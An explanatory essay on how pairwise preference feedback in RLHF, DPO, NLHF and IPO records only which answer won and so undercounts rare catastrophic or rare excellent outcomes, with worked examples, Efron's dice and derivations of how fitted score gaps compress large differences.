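# Why Pairwise Preference Feedback Undercounts Rare Catastrophic and Rare Excellent Outcomes

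## How comparisons between answers train a model

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of existing writing. At that stage, it may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. A second phase, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. Much of post-training has relied on pairwise comparisons, in which a judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The classic method for learning from these picks is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT, as Lambert (2026) recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

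A comparison records which answer the judge preferred, but not by how much. For most pairs of answers, this hardly matters. It may matter a great deal if one answer in many thousands would cause a disaster, or would be worth more than all the others combined, because the judge's choice is recorded the same way as for any other pair.

### From a judgement to a score

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) describe a single comparison as a prompt, $x$; two candidate answers, $y_0$ and $y_1$, which often come from the same model; and a label, $\ell$, which is 1 if the judge prefers $y_1$ and 0 if the judge prefers $y_0$. The developer chooses the prompts and the models that answer them. The judge supplies only the label, which holds one bit of information.

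The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, in a stage that used about 13,000 prompts. For each of another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. Each pair of answers in a ranking served as a comparison, so four answers gave 6 comparisons and nine gave 36. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a single label is weak evidence and the training method has to allow for disagreement.

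The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, does this by assuming that every answer has a hidden score and that the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as an answer to $x$. On the right, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this model to train simulated robots and game-playing agents. The paper compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where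 the difference between two players' ratings estimates how often one will beat the other.

Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the scale has no natural zero. OpenAI shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. A score of 2 means that an answer would usually be preferred to one with a score of 0, not that it is good or safe.

The formula also makes assumptions about how people judge. If judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, Bradley–Terry requires them to prefer A to C about 78% of the time, as Zhang and Ranganath point out, but real judges may not. Christiano and colleagues changed the formula to assume a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, since people make some mistakes however obvious the right choice is.

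Developers then need a program that can score answers no judge has seen. They take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train this reward model on the comparisons by minimising a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the reward model's parameters, $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ is the losing answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set. If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the loss on that pair is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the winner's score is higher by 1 and rises to 1.31 if it is lower by 1. Training reduces this loss, so it raises the scores of answers that resemble winners and lowers the scores of those that resemble losers.

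Besides ranking answers, OpenAI's contractors rated their overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for problems such as harmful advice or violent content. The loss doesn't use these ratings or checkboxes. OpenAI had earlier asked the contractors to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how someone would eventually use the text.

### From a score to a new policy

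The last stage changes the language model itself, which researchers at this point call a policy: a probability distribution over answers, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT went through this stage on 31,000 prompts without any new human labels. The objective, in the form that Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) give in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, is

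$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. OpenAI included the penalty because a policy that chases the score too hard ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

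This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model gives two answers equally often. A score gap of 1 then makes the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 3 makes it about 20 times as likely. The size of the gap directly affects behaviour at this stage, even though the labels behind the scores didn't record how much better one answer was than another. That size comes from how consistently one kind of answer beat another and from the shape of the logistic curve.

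Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons without training a separate reward model. It turns the solution above around, so that the score becomes $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt, which leaves a loss that contains nothing but the policy and its starting point:

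$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and training makes winners more likely, relative to the starting model, than losers. Shi and colleagues proved that with unlimited data DPO and RLHF reach equally good policies if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the ideal one. If only the policy can't represent its target, RLHF does at least as well as DPO; if only the reward model can't, DPO has the advantage. Both methods use the Bradley–Terry model and the same one-bit labels, so switching between them adds no information about margins.

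Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the single score with the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another. It sets up a game between two policies, in which each policy's payoff is the probability that the judge picks its answer. The solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The game has a solution even if judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no set of scores can reproduce. In that case, the solution mixes the three answers. Because the payoff is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, however much better the winning answer is.

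### Why developers ask for comparisons

Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than numerical scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people want. For each comparison, their judges watched two clips of one to two seconds each and took three to five seconds to respond. Comparing is easy because the judge does not need to keep a standard in mind. Scores can also be inconsistent, since one judge may give a 4 out of 5 to an answer that another gives a 3, and the same judge may grow stricter over an afternoon. Judges who score differently can still agree on which of two answers is better.

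Some developers collected strength of preference and then discarded it. Lambert describes early language-model work in which judges marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better, and the developers reduced each mark to a win or loss before training the reward model. Lambert also stresses that the winning answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. The same must be true of harm, so if both answers are dangerous, the less dangerous one is recorded as the winner.

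Comparisons no longer dominate post-training as they did in 2022. For problems whose answers a program can check, developers have largely moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method typically gives a reward of 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Lambert wrote in November 2026 that comparisons were still used for qualities that a program cannot check, such as tone, clarity and helpfulness, and that they had also been used to make models less harmful. Many systems combine the two methods. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, used both checkable problems and reward models for general preferences.

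The judge is now often an AI model instead of a person. A human comparison costs a dollar or more, and an AI comparison costs less than a cent. Leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage, though. A newer option is to have an AI model grade each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that prompt.

None of these replacements automatically restores the missing margin. A test that returns 0 or 1 gives the same 0 to a program that prints the wrong date and to one that would erase a customer's records. Rubrics do assign weights, but someone has to choose them. In one template that Lambert reproduces, the most important criteria are worth up to 5 points and a common mistake subtracts 1 or 2.

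### Terms for the size of a difference

Ordinal feedback gives only an order, such as "today is warmer than yesterday", while cardinal feedback also gives the size of the difference, such as "today is six degrees warmer". *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposed a cardinal alternative to the usual interface for collecting training data, which let a judge choose left, right or equal and stored the choice as 0, 0.5 or 1. The proposed interface accepted any number in between, such as 0.87, to express a weaker preference.

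Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, on a scale where the size of a difference is meaningful. If a useful answer has utility 1, a brilliant one 3 and a harmful one −50, the difference between useful and harmful is 51, more than 25 times the difference of 2 between useful and brilliant. Expected value is the average utility of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A policy that gives a useful answer 90% of the time and a harmful one 10% of the time has an expected value of 0.9 − 5 = −4.1.

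The standard argument in economics for treating preferences as utilities of this kind is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. It shows that anyone whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Lambert notes that designers of reward functions rely on this theorem even though real judges often violate its conditions. The theorem also needs choices between gambles, such as a certain modest result against a small risk of a terrible one, to determine the sizes of utilities, but judges in RLHF normally compare two finished answers.

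Win rate is the probability that a judge prefers a model's answer to one from a chosen opponent. A model whose answers win on 62 of 100 prompts has a win rate of about 62%. Zhang and Ranganath considered grades that rise when judges become more likely to prefer an answer, and that weight every prompt and answer by how often it occurs. They proved that the only such grades are win rate and versions of it that first apply an increasing function to the preference probabilities. Anyone who wants an average utility from the same data has to add an assumption, usually the Bradley–Terry model.

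A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds $s$ million dollars is $e^{-s}$. Losses above 20 million are about 22,000 times rarer than losses above 10 million. If the chance is instead $1/s^2$ for losses above one million, losses above 20 million are only four times rarer than losses above 10 million, and the same factor applies at every doubling. In this heavy-tailed case, one extreme loss can add more to the average than thousands of ordinary losses combined.

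Suppose a judge prefers a clear explanation to a slightly clumsy one and, in another comparison, prefers the correct dose of a medicine to a fatal one. Both comparisons enter the data in the same form, as a prompt, a winner and a loser. The data record which answer the judge preferred but not how much better it was, and losing that information can change which policy comes out ahead.

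## Winning more often and doing better on average

Three invented policies show how this can happen. All three do the same task, and each number is the utility of one finished result.

| Policy | Usual result | Rare result | Expected value | Win rate against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, every time | none | 1 | – |
| B | 2, with probability 99% | −1,000, with probability 1% | −8.02 | 99% |
| C | 0, with probability 99% | 1,000, with probability 1% | 10 | 1% |

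Suppose a judge sees one result from each of two policies and always picks the one with the higher utility. B beats A 99 times in 100, because its usual utility of 2 is higher than A's 1. But B's expected value is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −8.02, so A is much better for anyone affected by the results. C loses to A 99 times in 100, but its expected value of 10 is the highest of the three.

B also beats C in the 98.01% of cases where B gives 2 and C gives 0. Ranking by win rate therefore gives the order B, A, C, while ranking by expected value gives C, A, B. The judge chooses correctly every time, but a win by 1 and a loss by 1,001 count equally in the win rate.

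### How far a rare result can move each measure

Suppose a developer changes what a policy does in a fraction $p$ of cases and leaves the rest alone. Write $\nu$ for the old behaviour in those cases and $\nu'$ for the new. Let $W$ be the win rate against a fixed opponent and $V$ the expected value. Both are averages over the policy's results, so the unchanged cases cancel:

$$W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}} = p\,\big[W(\nu') - W(\nu)\big], \qquad V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}} = p\,\big[V(\nu') - V(\nu)\big]$$

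A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the first bracket lies between −1 and 1, and the win rate moves by at most $p$. The second bracket is unbounded. If a version of B always gives 2, changing 1% of its results to −1,000 lowers its win rate against A from 100% to 99% and its expected value by 0.01 × 1,002 = 10.02. If those results are −1,000,000 instead, the expected value falls by about 10,000, but the win rate is still 99%.

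The same arithmetic gives the point at which the two measures part. Let a policy do better than A by $g$ most of the time, and worse by $L$ with probability $p$. It wins more often than it loses whenever $p$ is below one half. It does better on average only if

$$(1-p)\,g > p\,L, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{g}{g+L}$$

For B, $g$ is 1 and $L$ is 1,001, so B does better on average only if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 1,002. If the chance is between 1 in 1,002 and 1 in 2, B wins most comparisons but does worse on average. C does better on average once its chance of success exceeds 1 in 1,000, but it doesn't win most comparisons until that chance exceeds 1 in 2.

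A rare bad result reverses the order only if it is bad enough. If B's bad result has a 1% probability, B is still better than A on average as long as that result is no worse than −98. Most differences between two answers to an ordinary question are probably well within that range, which is one reason comparisons have worked as well as they have.

### Win rates can run in a circle

Win rates put A, B and C in a clear order, but they don't always produce one, as four dice invented by the statistician Bradley Efron show.

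| Die | Faces | Average roll | Beats, two times in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.67 | Blue |
| Blue | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | Green |
| Green | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.33 | Yellow |
| Yellow | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 | Red |

Red beats Blue whenever Red shows a 4, and Blue beats Green whenever Green shows a 2. A player who kept switching to the die that usually beats the current one would go from Green, which has the highest average, to Blue and then to Red, which has the lowest. Two more switches, to Yellow and then to Green, would return the player to the starting die. Ranking the dice by average roll cannot produce a cycle like this, because each die has only one average.

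NLHF handles circular preferences by choosing randomly among options. Suppose two players each secretly choose a die, and the higher roll wins. One solution is to pick Blue half the time and Yellow half the time, so that no rival can win more than half the rolls. There are other solutions, but they all average exactly 3 per roll, while a player who always rolled Green would average 3.33.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give a smaller example with three policies. The first picks with equal probability from the results 2, 4 and 9, the second from 1, 6 and 8, and the third from 3, 5 and 7. All three average 5, so expected value doesn't distinguish them, but each beats the next five times in nine, and the third beats the first equally often. They also reuse the nine numbers as the scores that three judges give to three answers. Each judge ranks the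 answers consistently, but two of the three judges prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. A cycle in the data therefore doesn't show that any judge was confused.

### What comparisons alone can measure

These problems might prompt a search for a better way to grade a policy from the same data. Zhang and Ranganath's theorem rules out every option except forms of win rate, but it depends on two conditions.

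The first condition is preference-consistency. If there is only one prompt, one answer from the policy and one from the opponent, the grade must be an increasing function $h$ of the probability that a judge prefers the policy's answer. Without this condition, a policy could get a high grade by giving only answers that judges reject.

The other condition, prevalence-consistency, is about frequencies. If a policy behaves like one model 70% of the time and like another 30% of the time, its grade has to be the same 70–30 average of their grades, and likewise for mixtures of prompts and of opponents. The grades that meet both conditions all have the form

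$$\text{grade}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\mu}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the opponent. In the proof, preference-consistency fixes the grade for single answers, and prevalence-consistency then forces every other grade to be an average of those. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, the grade is the ordinary win rate. Other choices of $h$ stretch some parts of the scale from 0 to 1 and squeeze others.

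Expected value meets the condition on frequencies because it is also an average. It fails the other condition for the judge who compared A, B and C. Results of 0 and −1,000 both lose to A with certainty, so any choice of $h$ must give them the same grade, but their expected values differ by 1,000.

Zhang and Ranganath conclude that, on the basis of preference data alone, win rate is the only evaluation that can matter. Their theorem limits what a developer can measure from comparisons without further assumptions, but it is no reason to stop caring about average utility.

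If the five utilities were −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 instead of −1,000, 0, 1, 2 and 1,000, their order would be the same, so the judge would make exactly the same choices. But B would now average 1.97, A would still average 1, and C would average 0.03. So the comparisons can't show whether B is the best or the worst of the three policies on average.

Barakat (2026), in *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback*, proves a related result for games in which players learn only which of two actions is better for them. Regret, a common measure of success in such games, is how much better a player would have done by using the best single action throughout. Barakat constructs two games with identical comparisons and one sequence of moves that fits both. The player has no regret in the first game, but regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds in the second.

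Comparisons determine each player's best reply to any given moves by the others, because picking the best option in a known situation requires only a ranking. Adding up gains and losses across different situations also requires knowing their sizes. Barakat's result assumes that judges err equally often whether the gap is large or small. If they err less often on large gaps, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, repeated comparisons can reveal something about the size of the gap.

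### Which methods maximise the chance of winning

Critics of preference training sometimes describe it as maximising the chance of winning. For NLHF, that is literally true. Munos and colleagues define the goal as

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

which is the policy with the best win rate against its most dangerous rival. In one version of their training method, the model writes an answer, a blend of the current model and the starting model writes a rival answer, and a trained preference model estimates the chance that a person would prefer the first. That estimate is the reward. In practice, developers add a KL penalty. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the same game to diffusion models, has each player raise its win rate while staying close to the starting model.

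*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses an even simpler reward. The method samples several attempts from one policy, compares every pair, and rewards each attempt with the share of its comparisons that it won. In a group of ten, an attempt that loses all nine gets 0, whether it was slightly clumsy or ruinous. On simulated control tasks, the method learned from fewer samples than methods with a reward model, so the share of wins is a usable training signal. However, the tests covered noisy, circular and history-dependent preferences rather than rare disasters.

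RLHF maximises something slightly different. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives

$$\log\frac{P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)} = r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds that $y$ wins. The opponent's average score doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising the average reward is the same as maximising the average log-odds of winning. In Zhang and Ranganath's terms, RLHF uses the log-odds as $h$ if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds.

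A small change in win rate changes the log-odds most when one answer is almost certain to win. Raising the win rate from 99% to 99.9% raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9, while raising it from 50% to 50.9% adds only 0.04. In principle, RLHF can therefore treat a disaster as worse than an ordinary defeat if judges reject it more consistently, although learned scores level off once one kind of answer almost always wins.

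This description is only roughly right for DPO. DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF, but a model in training never quite reaches it, and Zhang and Ranganath show that the loss can improve while the win rate gets worse. One cause is that DPO learns from a fixed set of answers. Suppose the starting model gives only two answers, one good and one fair, and the comparisons contain only these. A new policy could rank the two correctly and still give a terrible third answer most of the time. Its DPO loss would be better than the starting model's because the third answer isn't in the data.

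Collecting fresh answers throughout training does not fully solve this. In another of Zhang and Ranganath's examples, the best answer starts with a probability of 10%. One policy leaves it there and improves the balance between two weaker answers, while another raises it to 80% but upsets that balance. The first policy has the lower loss, even though it wins less often. They therefore advise developers to choose between saved versions of a DPO model by win rate instead of loss.

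The choice of $h$ made little difference in their experiments. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two public datasets, using the plain probability, its logarithm and the log-odds as $h$, and none was consistently best. How well the optimisation went predicted the final win rate better than the choice of $h$ did. Because they measured success by win rate, the experiments cannot show which version handles rare extremes best.

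### Free improvements and trade-offs

Winning more often and doing better on average conflict only in some circumstances. Suppose B could replace each result of −1,000 with another 2 and change nothing else. Its win rate against A would rise from 99% to 100%, and its expected value from −8.02 to 2. A model can fix many faults in written answers this way. For example, it can usually leave out an insult without making the rest of the answer less useful.

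Zhang and Ranganath prove a general version. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds with finite scores and the policy can produce any mixture of answers, the best policies for every choice of $h$ are those that give only the highest-scoring answers. As long as judges tend to prefer the answer with the higher utility, these policies also have the highest average utility. Similarly, Swamy and colleagues note that if a single reward explains all the preferences, the game's solution is the policy that is best for that reward.

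The KL penalty limits even this kind of improvement. With the plain win rate as the objective, the solution is the one given earlier for RLHF, but with an answer's score replaced by $w$, its chance of beating the opponent, so the multiplier is $e^{w/\beta}$. Suppose that B is the starting model, A is the opponent and $\beta$ is 1. The chance of −1,000 falls from 1% to 0.37%, and the expected value rises to about −1.7, still worse than A. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the chance falls to less than one in two million. If the bad result were −1,000,000 instead, its chance would fall by exactly as much in each case, because it would also lose every time.

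The conflict becomes serious when the behavior that causes the rare harm is usually beneficial. For example, an agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of actions) might have to update a company's customer records. It can make a backup first, or skip the backup and finish a minute sooner. In one run out of a hundred, the update fails, and without a backup the records are lost. A judge who compares finished runs will prefer skipping the backup 99 times in 100.

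The agent has to decide about the backup before it knows whether the update will fail, so it cannot keep the 99 quick runs and drop the ruinous one. It can only choose between A and B, and training it to win as many of these comparisons as possible would teach it to choose B. A different $h$ can change that, because the agreement Zhang and Ranganath proved requires a policy that can choose its results freely. For example, the opponent could be an agent that always makes the backup, and $h$ could be the logarithm. If judges never prefer a ruined run, one such run in a hundred makes the shortcut's grade minus infinity, and the backup scores higher. But if judges prefer the ruined run even once in a thousand comparisons, the shortcut scores higher again. In both cases, the penalty depends on how unanimous the judges are, not on how much the lost records were worth.

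A lack of knowledge can also prevent a model from reducing harm without losing some benefit. A model that answers medical questions very confidently may please most readers and mislead a few. If it can't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, it can't remove only the wrong ones. It can become more cautious in all its answers, but then it loses some comparisons it used to win.

Such ties can also make RLHF and NLHF select different policies. Munos and colleagues describe three answers, here called weak, middling and strong, with Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. Under both methods, a policy that can choose freely will always give the strong answer. But suppose a policy can give strong answers only if it gives two weak ones for each. This blend has an average score of 0.73, above the middling answer's 0.69, so RLHF selects the blend. NLHF selects the middling answer, because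 it beats the blend in 50 comparisons out of 99.

This is a mild form of the choice between A and C, where an occasional excellent result has to make up for frequent poor ones. Munos and colleagues add that a KL penalty can create such a tie by itself, because it keeps the policy close to the starting model's proportions.

### Christiano's defence of comparisons

In an early essay, *Optimizing with comparisons*, Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons, argued that it is usually acceptable not to record how strongly a judge prefers one option to another. He gave the common reason for preferring comparisons, that they are easier than ratings, and added that useful ratings would have to be extremely consistent and sensitive enough to separate slightly different actions.

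The essay's proposal treats comparisons as the payoffs of a two-player game, much as NLHF later did. If training converges, it converges to the game's equilibrium. Christiano thought this equilibrium "perfectly fine" for most of the uses he had in mind, even if each comparison records only a win or a loss, because no alternative reliably outperforms what the trained system does. For every action $x$ that the system might take and any alternative $y$, there is some third action $z$ against which $x$ does better than $y$ does.

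If the judge compares finished results from A, B and C, the equilibrium is to play B every time, because B beats both of the others. The guarantee that no alternative reliably outperforms the equilibrium holds for B. A does not reliably outperform it, because B does far better than A when the opponent is A, and C does worse than B against all three. Yet B has the lowest expected value of the three. The guarantee rules out alternatives that are better most of the time, but not ones that are slightly worse most of the time and enormously better once in a while.

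The result changes if the judge compares the actions themselves and knows the odds. Someone who understands that skipping the backup carries a 1% risk of losing everything can say that making the backup is better. A judge who compares A, B and C this way prefers C to A and A to B, and the equilibrium becomes C. A one-bit answer is then enough, because the judge has already taken into account how good or bad the outcomes are.

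Christiano wrote about comparing actions, so this reading is fair to the essay. But it makes the judge's task hard, because in ordinary RLHF the judge sees two finished answers and has to infer from them what else might have happened.

The essay also allowed for graded comparisons, with values between −1 and 1. Suppose a judge reports the difference in utility divided by 2,000. B then scores 0.0005 for each of its many small wins over A and about −0.5 for its rare loss, for an average of −0.0045. Even a judge who sees only finished results would put A ahead of B on this scale. The error in this example comes from rounding each comparison to a win or a loss, not from comparing.

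Christiano did not expect ordinary training to deal with every kind of harm. *Learning with catastrophes* defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding through a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. It argues that preventing such events requires a different theoretical model. *Low stakes alignment* treats the opposite case separately, in which people care very little about any small number of decisions.

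Comparisons are easier to defend when the stakes are low, but win rates and averages can still disagree. Suppose a shortcut saves one minute in 99 runs out of 100 and wastes a 480-minute working day in the other. No single run is a catastrophe, but the shortcut loses nearly four minutes per run on average. A judge who compares finished runs will still choose it 99 times in 100.

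## How fitting scores to comparisons compresses large differences

RLHF first fits scores to the comparisons rather than counting wins directly. Scores have no upper or lower limit, so a wide enough gap could in principle show that one mistake is far worse than another. This is most likely to work when the catastrophe is visible in the answer and the judge marks that answer as worse. Suppose a patient asks how much of a medicine to take. One answer gives the correct dose, another gives a fatal dose, and the judge knows which is which.

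Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores depends only on how often judges pick the worse answer.

| Score gap | Chance that the worse answer wins | Expected number of such wins in 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 26,894 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 4,743 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 669 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 0.0002 |

If the true gap is 10, a developer needs about 66,000 comparisons of this kind for a 95% chance of seeing the answer with the fatal dose win at least once. Until that happens, the data fit a gap of 20 as well as a gap of 10. For comparison, OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to 33,000 prompts across all subjects for InstructGPT.

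Log-odds change fastest near certainty, so large score gaps differ from one another by only a fraction of a percentage point in how often the better answer wins. Judges' mistakes also matter most in this range. If judges click the wrong button once in 1,000 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is at most 6.9, however dangerous the worse answer is.

### Why the training signal fades

Let $d$ be the winner's score minus the loser's. The loss on one pair, and the rate at which it changes with $d$, are

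$$\mathcal{L}(d) = \log(1+e^{-d}), \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dd} = -\sigma(-d) = -\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

The size of this derivative is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the wrong result. It is 0.5 for a tied pair, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, so it is about 75 times smaller for a pair that the model already separates by 5 than for a tied pair. It is larger when the model ranks a pair the wrong way round, but it never exceeds 1, whether the model misranks two writing styles or two doses.

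In the simplest case, there is only one pair, and each training step widens the gap by the size of the derivative. The gap then reaches 5 after about 150 steps, 10 after about 22,000 and 20 after about 485 million. DPO's derivative shrinks in the same way, because its loss has the same form.

### When the judge never errs

The pull fades but never reaches zero. If the judge always rejects the fatal dose, widening the gap keeps lowering the loss slightly, so no finite gap is the best fit. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the ideal prediction for a pair is the log-odds of the preference, which is infinite when the preference is certain. Their main results assume that no preference is certain.

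Statisticians call a dataset separable if some set of scores ranks every pair in it correctly. Datasets are often separable when each pair has few votes. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two answers, and a single vote leaves no room for disagreement about that pair. Even with three votes on a pair where 80% of judges prefer the same answer, all three votes go to that answer about half the time.

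Fitting can produce the most extreme score gaps for the pairs with the least evidence. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The first option wins that single comparison with probability 73%, and the fitted gap between the two is then plus infinity. If it loses, the gap is minus infinity, and a policy trained on the scores chooses the third option, which is worse.

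*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that an infinite score gap drives the losing answer's probability to zero, however strong the KL penalty is. That would be welcome if the answer recommended a fatal dose, but the same thing happens to a slightly clumsy explanation that lost its only comparison, or to a good answer that lost because the judge made a mistake.

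Real reward models learn finite score gaps, for reasons that have little to do with the stakes. One is regularisation, which penalises extreme scores. Suppose that judges always reject both misspellings and fatal doses, that the model learns a separate gap for each fault, and that the penalty is 0.005 times the square of each gap. A fault that appears in one comparison then gets a gap of 3.4, while one that appears in 1,000 comparisons gets a gap of 9.3. If misspellings are the common fault, the model scores them as much worse than fatal doses. Cutting the penalty to a tenth would raise the smaller gap from 3.4 to 5.2, even though a fatal dose would be no more harmful than before.

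Early stopping has a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues note that reward models often get worse at predicting new comparisons after a single pass through the data, so developers have a reason to stop training while the gaps between scores are still growing. Generalisation also contributes, because a neural network cannot set each answer's score independently. It scores an answer that recommends a fatal dose partly by what that answer has in common with other losing answers, such as a careless tone.

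Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that these limits are crucial to RLHF, because an imperfectly fitted reward model keeps the policy near its starting point. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. In a small test with three options, they gave DPO one comparison of each pair. One option beat both of the others, and DPO moved all the probability to it at every strength of the KL penalty they tried.

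Zhu and colleagues propose a different remedy, which replaces the win-or-loss labels after each pass through the data with softer ones that partly reflect the model's own predictions. The model still learns accurate scores for pairs with many comparisons, but its scores for pairs with few comparisons barely change. This keeps a single mistaken vote from distorting the scores, but it also discards most of the information in a single correct vote on a rare disaster.

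### IPO sets the same target for every pair

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which keeps the gap finite by design. Its goal is the plain win rate with a KL penalty. It learns from comparisons by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

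The first two terms measure how far training has shifted the odds from the loser to the winner. DPO's loss keeps falling as this shift grows, whereas IPO penalises a shift above its target of $1/(2\beta)$ as much as one equally far below it. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the target is 5, which multiplies the odds in the winner's favour by about 150.

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and judges always prefer the first. DPO drives the second answer's probability to zero whatever $\beta$ is. IPO leaves it at 38% if $\beta$ is 1 and at 0.7% if $\beta$ is 0.1. "A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences", which introduced IPO, presents this as an advantage because $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves. But if the second answer recommends a fatal dose, 38% is far too high, and lowering $\beta$ would also weaken the penalty for moving away from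 the starting model on every other prompt.

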